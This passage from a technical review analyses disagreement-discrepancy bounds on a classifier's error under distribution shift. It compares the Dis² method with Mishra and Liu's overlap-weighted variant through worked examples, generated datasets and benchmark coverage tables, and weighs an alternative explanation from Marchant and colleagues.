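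The effect of the weights is easiest to calculate for two classes and an unrestricted critic. Let r = p_S(x)/p_T(x), as before. A perfect domain classifier trained on equal numbers gives s(x) = 1/(1 + r), so the critic minimises

−r · log q − log(1 − q) / (1 + r),

where q is the probability that it gives to ĥ's class. It disagrees where r < 1/(1 + r), which means where r is below about 0.62. Without the weights, it would disagree wherever r is below 1. The weights therefore make the critic agree on some inputs where disagreement would have raised the discrepancy, and this lowers the bound.

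The algorithm can be safer than the theorem behind it. In the two-tissue example, r is 0.2 for the second kind, so the weighted critic still disagrees there and reaches the full discrepancy of 0.4. The bound is then valid if the team uses the ordinary discrepancy in it. With a milder change, in which the second kind of tissue grows from 10% to 15% of patches, r is 0.67 and the weighted critic agrees with ĥ everywhere. The bound then falls short, staying at 4.8% before the sampling term while the true error rises to 6.2%. An ordinary critic would have had a discrepancy of 0.05, enough to cover the rise.

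A domain classifier that memorises its training data gives target inputs weights close to 1, which takes the method back to Dis². One that learns nothing gives every input a weight of one half, which weakens the reward for disagreement everywhere. Mishra and Liu compared networks of one to four layers and found that depth made little difference. Held-out accuracy averaged between 66% and 71%, and the mean error of the resulting bounds stayed between 0.122 and 0.128. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, however, with confidence and accuracy differing by about 15 points on average for the three-layer network they used.

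### The generated datasets

To study the conflict directly, Mishra and Liu generated 4,000 small datasets with two classes. They drew source and target points from two random Gaussian distributions in a plane and moved the target's centre towards the source's by a random fraction, called the overlap factor. A wavy curve with some noise determined the labels. Each dataset had about 2,000 training and 1,250 validation points per distribution. The classifier, the critic and the domain classifier were all networks with three layers of 16 units, so these critics were not linear.

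As the overlap grew, the Dis² critics began to disagree with ĥ on the source and still disagreed with it substantially on the target. The ODD critics kept agreeing with ĥ on the source and agreed with it more on the target. Their discrepancies were lower, and their bounds came closer to the true error. Inside the overlap, the difference between ĥ's error on the target and on the source stayed near zero, which supports the second assumption for data of this type. But Mishra and Liu only moved one cloud of points towards another. They didn't vary how common the difficult inputs were within the overlap, the change that breaks the assumption in the two-tissue example.

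### The benchmark results

On the image benchmarks, Mishra and Liu again used linear critics and set δ to 0.01. Each cell lists the Dis² result, then the ODD result.

| Critic | Domain-adversarial training? | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average overestimation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | No | 0.284 → 0.254 | 100% → 98.9% | None → 0.031 |
| Logits | No | 0.153 → 0.119 | 98.9% → 93.4% | 0.017 → 0.029 |
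| Logits, no sampling term | No | 0.100 → 0.094 | 68.1% → 49.5% | 0.078 → 0.080 |
| Features | Yes | 0.189 → 0.166 | 100% → 93.3% | None → 0.032 |
| Logits | Yes | 0.088 → 0.074 | 75.0% → 73.3% | 0.050 → 0.074 |
| Logits, no sampling term | Yes | 0.094 → 0.101 | 28.3% → 20.0% | 0.096 → 0.108 |

With logits and no domain-adversarial training, the average bound fell by almost four points. The percentages are consistent with 91 cases, of which one failed with Dis² and six with ODD. Mishra and Liu write that the share of invalid bounds "marginally overshoots" δ for a small range of values, and they suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. "Marginally" fits the size of the misses, about three points on average, but understates their frequency. At the δ they chose, at most 1% of bounds should fail, and 6.6% did. If the cases were independent and both assumptions held, the chance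 of six or more failures would be about one in 3,000. Many of the cases share a dataset, so the real probability is higher, but the result still casts doubt on the assumptions.

They also point out that in the cases where only ODD's bound failed, it was closer to the true error than the valid Dis² bound, which was 5.4 points too high on average. That is a good reason to use ODD to estimate the error, but not to use it as an upper bound.

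Without the sampling term, ODD was valid in about half the cases and, by the formula used earlier, exceeded the true error by only 1.3 points on average. It therefore overestimated the error about as often as it underestimated it, as one would expect of an unbiased estimator. Much of the 93.4% coverage came from the sampling term, so a team with very large samples would lose most of that protection. A team that only wants a lower bound could instead keep Dis² and raise δ from 0.01 to 0.20. This would also lower the average bound by about four points, and the team would know what risk it had accepted.

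Domain-adversarial training makes the problem worse, because it hides the differences that the domain classifier needs. ODD then finds a large overlap and discounts disagreement even where ĥ is often wrong. With critics on the logits, ODD failed in 16 of 60 cases, only one more than Dis², but the average shortfall grew from 5.0 to 7.4 points. With critics on the features, Dis² was valid in all 60 cases, while ODD failed in four. This small drop in coverage is more serious than it looks, because critics on the features were the safer choice for these networks.

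Mishra and Liu expect the largest gains when the overlap is large and ĥ does well on the target. The bounds hardly changed where target accuracy was low. They would probably also change little with pathology features, which encode the medical centre so strongly that most new patches would have weights close to 1. On CivilComments, ODD gave a much tighter bound that was still valid. It implied a target accuracy of at least about 63%, compared with 58% for Dis² and a true value of about 65%.

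### Conflict or surrogate?

In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant and colleagues suggest another reason for the unstable training that Mishra and Liu report. With more than two classes, the older surrogate loss for disagreement can favour the wrong answer in the overlap even when training minimises it. On this view, the problem is the loss rather than the overlap, and the loss needs replacing.

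This cannot explain the generated datasets or CivilComments, because both have two classes, and Marchant and colleagues prove that the surrogate is consistent in that case. The errors also go in opposite directions. In Marchant and colleagues' analysis, the surrogate's best critic disagrees too little, so a better loss tends to raise the bound, whereas Mishra and Liu complain of critics that disagree too much, and their remedy lowers the bound.

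The surrogate may still contribute on the benchmarks, depending on the scaling of its two terms. Mishra and Liu divide the source loss by log K and the target loss by log 2, whereas Marchant and colleagues omit both constants. For ten classes, including the constants moves the point at which an unrestricted critic switches from disagreeing with ĥ to agreeing from r = 0.56 to r = 1.85. The critic would then disagree with ĥ on inputs up to 85% more common in the source than in the target, which fits the loss of source agreement that Mishra and Liu describe. But such disagreements lower the discrepancy, so they can't be why the Dis² bound is too high.

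The results on the generated datasets are also evidence against Mishra and Liu's explanation. If the conflict had prevented the Dis² critics from reaching a high discrepancy, removing it should have produced critics with a higher one. Instead, the ODD critics had a lower discrepancy, even by the ordinary measure, since Δ and Δ_out were almost identical for every trained critic. The Dis² critics were therefore better at the task Rosenfeld and Garg had set. ODD gives tighter bounds because it looks for a less harmful critic, and only the added assumption about the overlap justifies using that critic for the bound.

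Mishra and Liu leave the variation between training runs to future work, so their results do not show how unstable the training was. One could also combine the two remedies by applying Mishra and Liu's weights to Marchant and colleagues' loss. A critic trained this way might lose less discrepancy because of the surrogate, but its bound would still depend on the assumption that fails when difficult inputs become more common inside the overlap.
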